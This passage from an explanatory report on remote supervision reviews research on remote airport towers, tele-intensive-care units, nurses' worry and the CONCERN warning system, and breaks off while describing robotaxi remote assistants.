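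Designers of remote operation centres have few examples to follow. Gernez, Mallam and colleagues write in *ROC architecture framework* that remote ship operation is becoming a practical reality, but that the industry has no dedicated design guidelines for these centres. The IMO said in its announcement of the code, *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), that there were still few fully crewless or remotely operated ships, although trials were increasing. Projects so far include the *Yara Birkeland*, an electric container ship designed to sail autonomously, and freight ferries that companies have tested in the Oslofjord.

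For ferries, the business case depends largely on removing the crew. An operator told Man and Persson that crews account for 50 to 60% of operating costs on short routes, but current rules still require people on board. While they do, an owner has to pay for both the crew and the shore centre, and the shore staff can still phone someone who can smell the engine room.

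## Airport control towers replaced by cameras

Some airports already use remote supervision, which shipping companies are still testing. A tower controller keeps aircraft from colliding with each other or with anything in their way on the ground, mainly by looking out of the window and talking to pilots by radio. In a remote tower, live video replaces the window, so the controller can work in another city. In 2015, Örnsköldsvik in Sweden became the first airport to operate this way, and London City followed in 2021.

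Remote towers are the strongest evidence so far that supervision from a distance can work. Before the first one opened, researchers had asked controllers what they looked for out the window and begun testing whether a screen could show it.

Airports replace control towers with cameras mainly to save money. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *ATC and AFIS services in a single-low density aerodrome* explains that small airports handle few flights relative to what their towers cost to run. Norway has gone furthest. Kongsberg's *Remote towers*, from a supplier of the equipment, counted 14 airports run from one centre in Bodø in April 2025. CAPA's *Avinor launches trial of multiple operations at remote tower centre in Bodo* (2026) gives the same number and a target of 21 by 2027. Controllers in Leipzig manage traffic at Saarbrücken and, since April 2022, Erfurt, according to the German Aerospace Center's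 (DLR's) *Remote tower prototype at Erfurt Airport*. With London City, that makes 17 airports. The true total is higher, because CAPA's *ATC* also names Sweden and Italy among the leading countries.

In November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that "digital towers" were operating at Bartow in Florida and Kenai in Alaska. These may not add to the total, because a digital tower can be on the airfield. PJ Media's *America’s First Digital Control Towers Are Online* (2026) quotes the supplier, Frequentis, describing an operations centre at Bartow airport.

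### From the mast to the screen

Fixed cameras, usually on a mast, film the airfield, and software joins their pictures into a panorama. DLR's prototype at Erfurt used eight high-definition cameras to cover all 360 degrees. A separate camera that turns and zooms replaces binoculars. AVweb's *Digital Towers Operational at Two Airports* lists optional additions: infrared cameras, on-screen labels that identify each aircraft, and microphones that carry the sounds of the airfield into the control room.

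Some features of a remote tower improve on a window. At night, controllers in a conventional tower can see almost nothing that doesn't carry a light, whereas an infrared camera may show a deer on the runway. On-screen labels identify each aircraft, so controllers don't have to look away to find out which is which. Microphones may pick up an engine that sounds wrong.

Fog can hide the whole airfield from an ordinary tower, so controllers already have a procedure for working without the view. They clear an aircraft by radio to a particular point, and the pilot reports on reaching it. This is slow, and often only one aircraft can move at a time. San Francisco loses about half its capacity when controllers cannot see the aircraft, while Stockholm Arlanda, with its widely spaced runways, can lose almost none if its ground radar is working.

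A remote controller whose video link failed could use the same procedure as long as the radio still worked. The radio therefore needs a connection that does not fail when the video does. A frozen picture could be more dangerous than a blank one, because an empty runway looks the same in a frozen picture as in a live one.

### Two lists of what controllers see

van Schaik, Roessingh and colleagues (2010), in *Assessment of visual cues by tower controllers*, were surprised to find hardly any literature on what a controller needs to see. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets the worldwide rules, requires visual observation but does not list the objects. The team, which included staff from the Swedish air traffic service and from Saab, a supplier of remote towers, worked through a controller's tasks and drew up a list of 31 visual features. They then asked seven controllers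 how far away they could see each one and how much it mattered for safety, on a scale from 0 to 6.

The controllers gave the highest ratings for detection to a vehicle on the runways or taxiways, an aircraft lining up to take off, an aircraft in the circuit around the airport, an animal on the runway, and the moment the wheels leave the ground. Debris on the runway and the puff of smoke from the tyres at touchdown received some of the lowest ratings. Some controllers regarded debris as the job of the staff who inspect the runway. All seven gave the top rating to judging whether the airspace was clear for an aircraft that had to abandon its landing.

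In *Visual Features Involving Motion Seen from Airport Control Towers*, Ellis and Liston used a more open method, asking ten controllers at San Francisco to imagine aircraft approaching, departing and taxiing, and to describe what they would look for. The answers included more about how aircraft behaved. Four controllers mentioned whether a pilot taxied "with authority", because a pilot who hesitates may be about to make a mistake and needs watching. Four used an aircraft's height and attitude (its angle in flight) to predict that it would abandon its landing. Three watched for a wing to dip before a turn, and three for engine smoke or heat at the start of take-off, although modern engines produce less of both. Seven of the 13 features identified helped controllers anticipate what would happen next, which is Endsley's third level of situation awareness.

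An informal signal, such as an aircraft taxiing hesitantly, is much harder to specify to a camera supplier than a vehicle of a certain size at a certain distance.

Ellis and Liston continued this work with 24 controllers and supervisors in *Static and Motion-Based Visual Features Used by Airport Tower Controllers*. Any list made by asking people leaves out cues they use without thinking. Only one of the ten San Francisco controllers mentioned checking that the landing gear was down, and Ellis and Liston thought this was probably because controllers do it automatically. The seven controllers in van Schaik and colleagues' study rated recognising the gear as unimportant, and the researchers dropped it from the list they used to work out how sharp the cameras had to be.

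### How sharp the picture has to be

Van Schaik and colleagues calculated how many pixels a system needs for each degree of the view. Detecting an object means noticing that something is there, and recognising it means telling what kind of thing it is. For recognition, they multiplied the distance by 0.14 and divided by the size of the object. A vehicle two metres across at 1,700 metres therefore needs about 119 pixels per degree (118 in their rounded table).

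| Feature | Distance | Pixels per degree to detect it | Pixels per degree to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft lining up | 1,400 m | 14 | 80 |
| Vehicle | 1,700 m | 21 | 118 |
| Animal | 1,500 m | 37 | 210 |
| Aircraft in the circuit | 4,000 m | 41 | 229 |
| Large bird | 1,500 m | 51 | 289 |

Typical systems at the time provided 30 to 40 pixels per degree, enough to detect most of the important features but not to recognise any of those in the table. A controller might see a speck on the runway and have to zoom in to find out whether it was a dog or a box. Controllers in a tower use binoculars for this, which they can raise faster than they can steer a camera.

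These figures apply to good daylight. The team removed the lowest-rated features before calculating them, because a system that could show everything would have cost too much. The team gave no figures for features that a controller has to judge over time, such as whether an aircraft is slowing down enough.

Flat screens also remove the slight difference between the two eyes' views that helps people judge depth. That matters less at an airport than in most workplaces. The seven controllers' tower was about 700 metres from the middle of the runway, and at that distance both eyes see almost the same picture. Squeezing a wide view onto a narrower bank of screens may matter more, because it changes how far and how fast an aircraft appears to move.

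### Tower and screen side by side at Erfurt

Fürstenau, Mittendorf and Friedrich (2014), in *Model-Based Analysis of Two-Alternative Decision Errors*, analysed a July 2012 comparison of Erfurt's control tower with a remote camera room. Eight controllers took part in pairs. One member of each pair sat in the tower, and the other sat in a ground-floor room that had no view of the airfield but was equipped with a 200-degree panorama on five screens and a zoom camera. They swapped places for the second session. In each session, a twin-engined test aircraft flew round the airport up to 14 times while both controllers, neither of whom was controlling the traffic, answered the same questions about it against a time limit.

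The table counts a question left unanswered as a mistake. A false "yes" means that the controller reported something that was not the case.

| Question | Correct "yes", tower | Correct "yes", remote | False "yes", tower | False "yes", remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the aircraft banking repeatedly? | 81% | 60% | 20% | 39% |
| Is its altitude changing? | 77% | 70% | 12% | 6% |
| Are its landing lights off? | 94% | 65% | 28% | 72% |
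| Is it on the correct glide path? | 88% | 88% | 33% | 22% |
| Is the landing gear down? | 91% | 77% | 22% | 37% |

The remote controllers did as well as their colleagues in the tower on the two questions about height, which they could answer from a radar display. They did significantly worse on the three that they could answer only by looking. The hardest was whether the landing lights were on, which took the remote controllers 95 seconds on average to decide, against 27 in the tower. They often guessed that the lights were off when they couldn't see them.

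If unanswered questions are left out, the two positions show no significant difference except in false reports that the lights were off. The result therefore depends on how unanswered questions are counted. Fürstenau and colleagues counted them as errors because they took silence to mean doubt, since controllers are trained to decide only when they are very sure. The remote controllers still did worse on the visual questions when the analysis counted half of the unanswered questions as correct. In real work, a controller who is unsure about the landing gear can ask the pilot, so failing to answer in time is less serious than answering wrongly, though it still uses up seconds near the end of an approach.

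Each landing gear wheel was 65 centimetres across, and the researchers estimated that it would not be visible on the panorama until the aircraft was within 500 metres. Controllers had to answer questions about the gear at 1.5 kilometres, 1 kilometre and 500 metres, so they spent time finding the aircraft with the zoom camera, which they steered with a pen. Fürstenau and colleagues suspected time pressure was a major cause of the errors, though they had not designed the experiment to test this. In *Remote Control Towers*, Fürstenau suggested better training and a sharper zoom camera that tracks aircraft automatically.

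The controllers came from other airports, so they lacked the local knowledge that might have helped them, and the equipment was a prototype. Remote control at Erfurt began nearly ten years after this test. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well current systems perform, but they showed what designers had to improve.

### How many pictures a second

High-resolution video of a whole airfield takes a lot of bandwidth, and sending fewer frames per second would save money. Fürstenau and Ellis (2015), in *Videopanorama Frame Rate Requirements Derived from Visual Discrimination of Deceleration*, tested how a lower frame rate affects the ability to judge whether a landing aircraft is braking hard enough. Controllers use this judgement to predict when the runway will be free, and it is one of those for which the earlier calculation had no figure.

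Thirteen German controllers watched 60 simulated landings of an Airbus A319. One group watched at 6 frames a second, another at 12 and the third at 24. The aircraft stopped on the runway in 20 landings and overran it in the other 40. The controllers had to predict the outcome as early as they could, and usually answered 10 or 11 seconds after touchdown.

At 6 frames a second, controllers recognised 45% of the aircraft that were going to stop. The figure rose to 55% at 12 frames and 78% at 24. They wrongly predicted a stop in 14% of the overruns at 6 frames, 11% at 12 and 6% at 24. Controllers in the 6- and 12-frame groups said the aircraft seemed to be moving "too fast".

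In a second analysis of the same data, *Determination of Frame Rate Requirements for Video-panorama-based Virtual Towers*, Ellis, Fürstenau and Mittendorf found that all 13 controllers leaned towards predicting an overrun. Some of this bias was reasonable, since most of the aircraft did overrun, but it was stronger at lower frame rates. Wrongly predicting an overrun is usually safer than missing one, though it could lead a controller to tell the next aircraft to abandon its landing unnecessarily.

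The first analysis estimated that a video feed would need 35 to 40 frames a second to match the view from a window, and the second estimated 30 to 80. Both estimates are extrapolations, because nobody in the experiment saw more than 24 frames a second.

Jakobi and Hagl (2018), in *Effects of Lower Frame Rates in a Remote Tower Environment*, found much less harm from low frame rates. They showed participants recorded traffic from Braunschweig at 2, 5, 10 and 15 frames a second. Blinking lights on vehicles became hard to see at 2 frames a second, because a light can flash between frames. But the frame rate did not affect how far away participants could spot an aircraft, which depends on the sharpness of the picture.

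The participants also agreed that they could control the traffic in the video at 5 frames a second, although the controllers in the braking experiment had missed more than half of the stopping aircraft at 6. The two studies used different tasks, so they do not contradict each other. Still, a company that chose its frame rate by asking controllers whether the picture was good enough could easily choose one too low for judging speed.

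### What regulators ask for

In Europe, a remote tower has to meet the ordinary rules for air traffic services, aerodromes and controllers' licences. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains how to apply these rules in its *Guidance Material on remote aerodrome air traffic services* (2023), which lists the issues to consider for organisations that want to open a remote tower and for the authorities that decide whether to approve it. The 2019 edition covered procedures, technology, staffing and how to manage the change from the old tower, according to remote-tower.eu's *New EASA supporting regulatory material (“soft law”) for remote tower operations published*. That edition also referred to ED-240A, a technical standard from the European aviation standards body EUROCAE. The British regulator adopted EASA's guidance in January 2021, as UK CAA's *Remote tower operations* (2021)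 records.

International rules don't specify what a controller must be able to see from an ordinary tower, so it is hard to show that a remote tower is equivalent. The FAA's draft *Overarching Remote Towers Operational Visual Requirements* (2019) addresses this by breaking the controller's work into 91 requirements. Each one refers to a paragraph of the FAA's air traffic control manual and specifies the visual task involved, such as detecting or recognising an object. Testers can then check whether controllers can do each task using the screens, which is more precise than asking whether the video looks as good as the view from a tower.

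This approach is limited because a manual contains only the cues its writers thought of. Fürstenau and colleagues point out that controllers use visual features beyond those regulators typically require. A system could pass all 91 checks and still make it hard to notice a hesitant pilot. Side-by-side trials like the one at Erfurt can catch some of these losses if someone thinks to ask about them.

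Approval can also fail for commercial reasons. Saab's remote tower at Leesburg, Virginia, began providing services in 2018, and the FAA judged it operationally viable in 2021. But Saab withdrew from the approval process, and the FAA ended the programme in June 2023, according to AVweb. Controllers moved into a temporary mobile tower. The FAA gave its first design approval in September 2026, to Frequentis, initially only for single-runway airports in the class of controlled airspace typical of smaller airports. RTTNews' *FAA Deploys First Digital Air Traffic Control Towers In Florida And Alaska* (2026) reports that the agency had spent years testing to develop its standards.

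Evidence on safety since the first remote towers opened is mostly indirect. Leesburg's tower ran for about five years, and Norway kept adding airports to its centre, which would be surprising if controllers were regularly missing aircraft. This is much weaker evidence than a comparison of incident rates with ordinary towers, which would take a long time at small airports. If serious incidents happened once in every 100,000 flights with either kind of tower, an airport with 5,000 flights a year would average one every 20 years.

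### One person, several airports

The largest savings may come from having each controller handle more than one airport. Kearney (2019) estimated that each remote tower could save about €2.21 million a year. But the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA, 2024) cites research from SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, which concluded that remote towers were not attractive on cost if each controller handled only one airport at a time. Inavate's *Air traffic at 23 Norwegian airports to be remotely operated* describes running up to three airports from one workstation as a prerequisite for Norway's expansion of remote towers.

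Since 2014, IFATCA has opposed controlling several airports at once. It reports that EASA now thinks there is enough data and guidance to introduce the practice safely, though EASA accepts that it is less mature and still has technical and human factors problems. The dispute is therefore partly about whether to solve those problems before the service starts or while it is running.

On 12 February 2026, Avinor, which runs the Bodø centre, started a trial with four pairs of Norwegian airports: Rørvik and Namsos, Mehamn and Hasvik, Vardø and Berlevåg, and Røst and Svolvær. Avinor calls it a world first for digital towers and is evaluating it continuously with the airline Widerøe and Norway's aviation authority. In a statement reposted by British Aviation Group (2026), an Avinor executive said the arrangement would give more flexibility and better contingency options "without compromising safety".

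Even a successful trial will not settle IFATCA's objection. The people handling two airports are flight information officers, who tell pilots about traffic and weather but do not issue clearances as controllers do. Results from quiet pairs of regional airports would be weak evidence of how well a controller could separate aircraft at two busier ones.

Flights at quiet airports seldom overlap, and an operator who sees two coming at once can often ask one to wait, but an aircraft in an emergency may be unable to. Operators also have to be watching to catch the anticipatory cues that Ellis and Liston collected, and an operator who is following a landing at Namsos will not notice a pilot hesitating at Rørvik. The carryover errors that worried the ferry experts could happen here too, for example if an operator applies one airport's wind reading or taxiway closure to another.

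### Why an airport is easier to reproduce

Controllers lost little information from smell, touch or vibration when cameras replaced the tower, because they already worked behind glass, hundreds of metres from the aircraft. They still speak to pilots by radio, as they did before. By contrast, a ship's officer who moves ashore can no longer feel the deck, and a nurse who moves to a monitoring room can no longer touch the patient.

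A panorama also shows everything in the camera's view, including things nobody thought to list, while most dashboards show only selected measurements. The level display at Taum Sauk, for example, showed operators one number. If the picture is sharp and smooth enough, a controller can notice a pilot's hesitation even though no engineer planned for it. Controllers can often check what they see against radar, which helped at Erfurt, and the pilot on board can report what the cameras miss.

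An airport does not move, so its cameras can have fixed positions and permanent cables, while a ship at sea depends on a satellite link. Controllers can also slow traffic when they cannot see. Doctors and nurses rarely have that option with a patient who is getting worse.

The inventories list what controllers said they saw, so they omit what controllers heard from colleagues or picked up from airport staff in passing. Better cameras would not capture this information, and a microphone on the mast can send engine noise to the control room but not a conversation on the tower stairs.

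## Intensive care supervised from another building

Unlike tower controllers, who worked behind glass long before they had cameras, nurses work within reach of their patients. They can feel that a hand has gone cold, hear a patient pause for breath mid-sentence, or notice that a talkative patient has become quiet. In some hospitals, doctors and nurses in another building now help supervise intensive care over video and data links. They can read a heart rate as well as anyone at the bedside, but they depend on a camera or a colleague in the room for colour, touch and mood.

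### What makes nurses worry

Many hospitals have a rapid response team, which ward staff can call to a patient who is getting worse. They usually call when a vital sign, such as heart rate or blood pressure, crosses a set limit. Some hospitals also let a nurse call because of worry alone, while others count worry only alongside abnormal vital signs or not at all.

In *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) looked for the signs behind this worry in 18 studies of general hospital wards. They extracted 170 descriptions, merged them into 37 signs and sorted those into ten groups. Agitation appeared in ten of the studies. Nurses described patients who wanted to sit in a chair instead of bed, could not get comfortable in either, pulled at their tubes or kept pressing the buzzer. They described patients' colour with words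 such as dusky, ashen and "porcelain pale". The breathing signs included gasping, wheezing and being unable to finish a sentence.

Other descriptions were vaguer, such as a look in the patient's eyes or a face that didn't look normal for that patient. In 11 studies, nurses said they had known something was wrong but could not explain how.

Many of these signs depend on comparing patients with how they were earlier. Someone can become much paler or quieter than the day before without crossing any alarm limit. A husband or daughter may know better than the nurse how the patient normally looks and talks, but the 37 signs do not include remarks by relatives, and only two studies mentioned patients saying that they felt unwell.

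In seven of the 18 studies, nurses were worried before the vital signs got worse. This is promising but weak evidence that worry predicts deterioration, because the research was retrospective. A nurse whose patient collapsed is likely to remember feeling uneasy, and may have forgotten the patients who worried her but went home as planned. Most of the studies also had quality problems, as Douw and colleagues acknowledge.

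### How often the worry is right

A better test records the nurse's worry before anyone knows the outcome. The review led to a checklist for doing this, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score (DENWIS). *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) describes a study that used DENWIS and concluded that it improved on calling criteria based on vital signs. That study did not include medical wards, and the checklist covered specific changes as well as the nurse's overall feeling.

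Romero-Brufau and colleagues tested the overall feeling by itself on two medical and two surgical units at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. At the start of each shift, nurses gave every patient a "Worry Factor" from 0 to 4, and updated it if they became more worried. A score of 0 or 1 meant the nurse did not think the patient was deteriorating. The researchers collected scores for 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one nurse's shift).

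The nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations. For each one, three reviewers who did not know the nurse's score went through the patient's record. In 380 cases (77%), at least two of the three agreed that the patient had been deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a doctor's visit.

High scores were rare, but a transfer to intensive care was much more likely after one. On an average day, a patient had a 0.15% chance of needing a transfer. The chance was 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a 4. The likelihood ratios, which measure how much a score should raise the estimated odds of a transfer, were 17.8 for a 3 or 4 and 40.4 for a 4. Most patients with a high score still did not go to intensive care within a day, but some may have been deteriorating and been treated on the ward, so their scores were not necessarily false alarms.

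The scores' ability to predict transfers within 24 hours measured 0.92 or 0.96, depending on how the researchers grouped them, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that most published early warning scores, which calculate risk from vital signs and other measurements, perform less well.

The comparison makes the nurses' judgment look somewhat better than it was, because they could see the vital signs too. The researchers could not separate what the nurses sensed from what they worked out from the numbers. The nurses may also have caused some of the transfers they predicted. When a score rose to 2 or more during a shift, they phoned a doctor or another senior clinician in at least 93% of cases, and such a call can lead to a transfer.

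It is harder to know how many deteriorating patients the nurses missed. If a nurse did not worry and the patient recovered without an emergency call or a transfer, nobody reviewed the case. The Mayo Clinic also selects its nurses carefully, so another hospital might get less accurate scores.

Experience made nurses' warnings more reliable. Reviewers confirmed 68% of the warnings from nurses with less than a year in the job and 79% of those from nurses who had been there longer. Nurses have good conditions for learning because they spend more time with patients than doctors do and soon find out which of their worries were justified.

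Even at the bedside, a nurse's worry does not always get a response. The clinician the nurse phoned came to see the patient in only 29% of cases when the score rose to 2, and in 43% when it rose to 4. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, found that hospitals often accept worry as a reason to escalate care when other signs are normal, although its meaning is not always clear. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026) describes how nurses struggle to justify a concern based on subtle changes if the vital signs are normal or a computer model has not yet reached its warning threshold.

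### What a remote team can see

An intensivist is a doctor who specialises in intensive care. Experts recommend having one on site, but there are not enough of them. According to Medical Xpress (2009), this shortage led hospitals to adopt the tele-intensive-care unit, or tele-ICU, which lets intensivists look after patients in several units at once.

In a typical tele-ICU, bedside monitors send heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen levels to screens in another building. The remote doctors and nurses can also open test results and patient records, and software alerts them to readings that look dangerous. With a camera and microphone in the room, they can look at the patient and talk to the bedside nurse. Some hospitals let remote doctors order drugs, tests and changes to a ventilator, while others limit them to advice except in an emergency. Either way, someone at the bedside has to carry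 out the treatment.

The table compares the ten groups of signs that Douw and colleagues found with what this equipment can transmit. Their study did not cover remote care, so the last column is an inference from the capabilities of monitors, cameras and microphones.

| What worried nurses | Studies (of 18) | What could reach a remote team |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing | 9 | Rate and oxygen level from the monitor; effort and noise by camera and microphone |
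| Circulation | 9 | Heart rhythm and blood pressure from the monitor; colour from a good camera; cold or clammy skin only through the nurse |
| Temperature | 3 | A thermometer reading; shivering on camera |
| Mental state | 9 | Slow or confused answers, if someone talks to the patient over the link |
| Agitation | 10 | Movement on camera, if someone is watching |
| Pain | 8 | What the patient or the nurse reports |
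| Recovery not going as expected | 7 | Notes and test results, if they are up to date |
| Patient says they feel unwell | 2 | A conversation over the link |
| Patient does not look right | 11 | Part of it, by camera |
| Nurse knows but cannot say why | 11 | The nurse's word |

Cold or clammy skin can't be transmitted, but most of the other physical signs can. Most of these reach the remote team only if somebody happens to be looking at that patient, and a doctor covering several units can look at only a few patients at a time. The microphone could also carry designed sounds, such as the tone of a pulse oximeter, but this would create the same problem as listening to six ships' engine rooms.

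Evidence about worry on ordinary wards does not apply directly to intensive care, and Douw and colleagues excluded studies that covered only intensive care units. Intensive care patients are monitored continuously, so staff may see trouble sooner from the readings, and worry may add less. But many of these patients are sedated or on a ventilator and cannot say that they feel worse, so someone else has to notice.

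### Trials of tele-intensive care

Thomas, Lucke and colleagues (2009), in *Association of Telemedicine for Remote Monitoring of Intensive Care Patients*, studied six intensive care units at five US hospitals before and after remote monitoring began. They found no overall reduction in deaths or in the length of patients' stays. Survival improved among the sicker patients, but outcomes among the less sick either did not improve or got worse.

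Monitoring by an additional expert might well help the sickest patients most, since they have more emergencies. It is less obvious why the other patients would do worse, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the hospitals over the same period.

The remote doctors in this study also lacked information they needed. Kim points out in *Clinical question* that they had various data in real time but not the local doctors' orders or progress notes, and that staff had to fax the notes every day. A remote doctor could therefore see a patient's blood pressure fall without knowing what the bedside doctor thought was wrong or which drug they had just ordered. NASA's controllers had found a colleague's conclusion more useful than a colleague's data, but the remote doctors could receive the local doctors' conclusions a day late. Kim thought the study's limitations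 ruled out any conclusion about telemedicine.

Two years later, Lilly, Cody and colleagues reported a much better result in *Hospital Mortality, Length of Stay, and Preventable Complications Among Critically Ill Patients*. They studied an academic medical centre before and after it introduced a tele-ICU. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found lower odds of death with the tele-ICU. Patients also had shorter hospital stays and fewer preventable complications, and staff followed recommended practice more closely.

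The full title of that paper refers to "reengineering" critical care processes, and that reengineering is probably a large part of the explanation. The remote team took part in care throughout the day, and the hospital changed its working practices as well as who monitored the patients. Some of the benefit could have come from ensuring that staff gave every patient the standard preventive treatments. That takes a checklist and persistence, and someone in another building can do it without noticing that a patient looks grey.

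Unlike those two studies, the TELESCOPE trial in Brazil, whose results appeared in *JAMA* in 2024, assigned remote care at random. *Statistical analysis of a cluster-randomized clinical trial* describes its design. The researchers randomised 30 whole intensive care units either to usual care or to daily rounds led by an intensivist over a video link. The remote doctor went through the patients with the local doctors, nurses and other staff. The main outcome was how long patients stayed in intensive care.

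The rounds did not shorten those stays. *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial*, written for a second trial, reports that they did not clearly improve measures of how well staff delivered care either. It also describes ERIC, a randomised trial in the Berlin area in which a remote quality-improvement programme got staff to follow agreed standards of care more closely but showed no direct improvement in patients' outcomes.

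Later observational results from Brazil look better than the trial's. In a programme for COVID-19 patients, *Impact of Tele-Intensive Care Units on the Clinical Outcomes* (2026) links lower intensive care mortality and shorter stays to remote rounds on more of a patient's days. It is hard to tell whether the rounds caused these outcomes, because a well-run unit may both hold its rounds more reliably and keep more patients alive, and a patient who dies within hours of arriving may never be discussed on a round.

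### Why the results differ

The term "tele-ICU" covers very different services. Thomas and colleagues studied remote monitoring, TELESCOPE tested a daily meeting, and Lilly and colleagues studied a hospital that redesigned much of its routine. A daily meeting gives a unit an expert's opinion, but it doesn't help a patient who starts to deteriorate six hours after it ends.

A hospital with no intensivist also stands to gain more from a remote one than a hospital that already has one on the ward. The planners of the second Brazilian trial suspect that the first relied too heavily on the intensivist. Their protocol, *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices*, adds coordinated care from a wider team and a programme to manage quality and safety. All 25 units receive the new service, but in a random order, so that the researchers can compare units that have it with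 units still waiting. The trial was due to run until January 2026, and the plan for analysing it appeared that October.

A remote doctor also needs the local team's cooperation. If the team sees the service as an inspection, or accepts instructions only in a crisis, the remote doctor may spot a problem early but have no effect on the patient's care. The Mayo Clinic figures show how often clinicians in the same hospital stayed away after a worried nurse phoned, so a remote doctor who phones a busy unit may not get a response either.

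In all these studies the remote team worked with nurses who stayed at the bedside. The results therefore measure the effect of adding remote experts, and do not estimate what patients would lose if a hospital moved its bedside nurses to the monitoring room. A poor result also does not show that the remote experts failed because they could not smell, touch or properly see the patient.

### CONCERN: inferring worry from the chart

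Another approach is to let the nurses keep noticing problems and to transmit their concern. Nurses already write down many of their concerns, for instance as comments beside a blood pressure reading, but colleagues rarely look at these. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with paper charts, where a worried nurse could make a chart stand out by putting a piece of coloured paper at the front or circling a value in red. Air traffic controllers did much the same when they pushed a problem strip out of line. The electronic record had no equivalent, so the researchers looked for traces that worried nurses unintentionally leave in it.

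Their system is called CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses). It relies mainly on metadata, such as what kind of entry a nurse made and when. Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025) gives three examples of the patterns it uses:

- A nurse checks a patient more often than usual, such as measuring the breathing rate every two hours on an ordinary ward.
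- A nurse makes a check at an odd time, such as taking vital signs in the middle of the night.
- A nurse does not give a scheduled drug when it is due, typically because the patient is unstable.

Suppose a nurse thinks at midnight that a patient looks a little grey. The vital signs are normal, so she has no grounds for an emergency call, but she checks again at two and at four. All the readings she enters are normal, so a score based on vital signs stays low. CONCERN can still raise its estimate of the risk, because nurses do not usually take three sets of readings overnight from a patient who is doing well.

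A machine-learning model combines these patterns and gives a little weight to words of concern in the nurses' notes. Every hour it gives the patient a green, yellow or red score, which doctors and nurses can see in the electronic record. In earlier work, the system identified deterioration up to 42 hours sooner than models using only physiological measurements.

### The CONCERN trial

*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for a trial that randomised hospital units instead of individual patients. This suits a warning system, because staff who see scores for some of their patients might treat the others differently. *Nature Medicine* published the results in April 2025. The trial lasted a year and covered 74 units in two US healthcare systems, with 33,024 hospital stays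 in units where staff saw the scores and 27,869 in units where they did not.

The risk of death was 35.6% lower in the units with CONCERN, but deaths were rare in both groups. NEJM Journal Watch gives the rates as 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, a difference of four deaths in every 1,000 stays.

The risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, fell by 7.5%. The researchers reported an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, although the adjusted ratio of 0.91 that Patient Safety Solutions quotes would mean about 9%. But unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%. David Albers, one of the researchers, works at the university CU Anschutz, which attributes the rise to staff recognising the danger in time. Some of the extra transfers may have been unnecessary, but many of them probably helped, since deaths fell at the same time.

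Albers also said that 12% more people left the hospital alive. About 99% of patients survived in both groups, so survival can't have risen by 12%. He may have been referring to how quickly patients went home.

This is a remarkably large effect for a coloured score in a medical record. Warning systems based on physiological measurements have had mixed results, and CONCERN may do better because it gives doctors information that is missing from the vital signs. The display could also have reminded staff to pay attention to patients at risk. Staff in the CONCERN units knew they had it, and the system's developers led the trial. The randomised design is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison, but a second trial by a separate team would make the size of the effect easier to believe.

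### What would break it

CONCERN depends on nurses having some choice about when to check a patient and what to record. Sarah Rossetti, who led the trial, said in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system "would not work" without the decisions and expert opinions behind nurses' entries. Several ordinary changes in a hospital could weaken the connection between nurses' judgment and their entries, though none was the subject of the trial.

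Automated charting is the most direct threat. If a wearable sensor records every patient's vital signs every 15 minutes, there will be far more readings, but their timing will no longer depend on whether anyone was worried. A reading from two in the morning will look the same whether or not the patient had frightened the nurse. The developers could try to preserve this information by labeling the readings a nurse chose to take, but nurses will have less reason to take their own when they can always look up a fresh one.

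A policy change could have a similar effect. If managers require checks every two hours on every patient, frequent checks stop being unusual. On a badly understaffed night, nurses may be too busy to make extra visits or may enter all their readings at the end of the shift. The records of the patients who most need attention could then look the least worrying. The developers would have to notice when charting habits changed and retrain the model.

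The scores could also influence the behaviour they measure. A yellow score may prompt a nurse to check the patient more often, and the extra checks may push the score towards red even if the patient is no worse. A doctor might also dismiss a nurse who phones with a concern because the score is green. Hospitals could guard against that by letting nurses call the rapid response team whatever the score.

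### Reading the nurse instead of the patient

CONCERN preserves less of the informal signal than its results might suggest. A red score means that nurses have been behaving as though they were worried, but it doesn't show whether the patient is cold, confused or an odd colour, so the doctor has to go and look or ask the nurse. The score is still useful because it can reach a doctor who wasn't there when the nurse became uneasy, including one in another building. It also works when nurses can't put their worry into words, or when they can but nobody reads their comments.

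Bedside staff still have to do the noticing. A tele-ICU camera can replace some of it when a remote doctor has a reason to look at a particular patient, and CONCERN could supply that reason. Neither lets the remote team feel a cold hand. If a hospital used CONCERN's success to justify having fewer nurses on the ward, it would also lose some of the observations that the scores depend on.

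## Robotaxis and their remote assistants

Hospitals with remote doctors still keep nurses at the bedside, but a robotaxi carries only passengers, some of whom are asleep. When the car's software can't work out what to do, it sends a request to a remote assistant, who looks at pictures from the car's cameras and replies.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent questions about remote assistants to seven American companies. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), his office's report, compares the answers. None of the companies would disclose how often assistants step in, so outsiders cannot tell how much the cars depend on them.

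### Advising a car and driving it

An assistant who advises a car answers a question about the scene or suggests a path, and the car's software determines whether and how to act on the advice. A remote driver controls the steering and speed directly. Six of the seven companies told Markey that their assistants only advise. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks to dispatchers, who already help human truck drivers with problems such as an unusual road closure.

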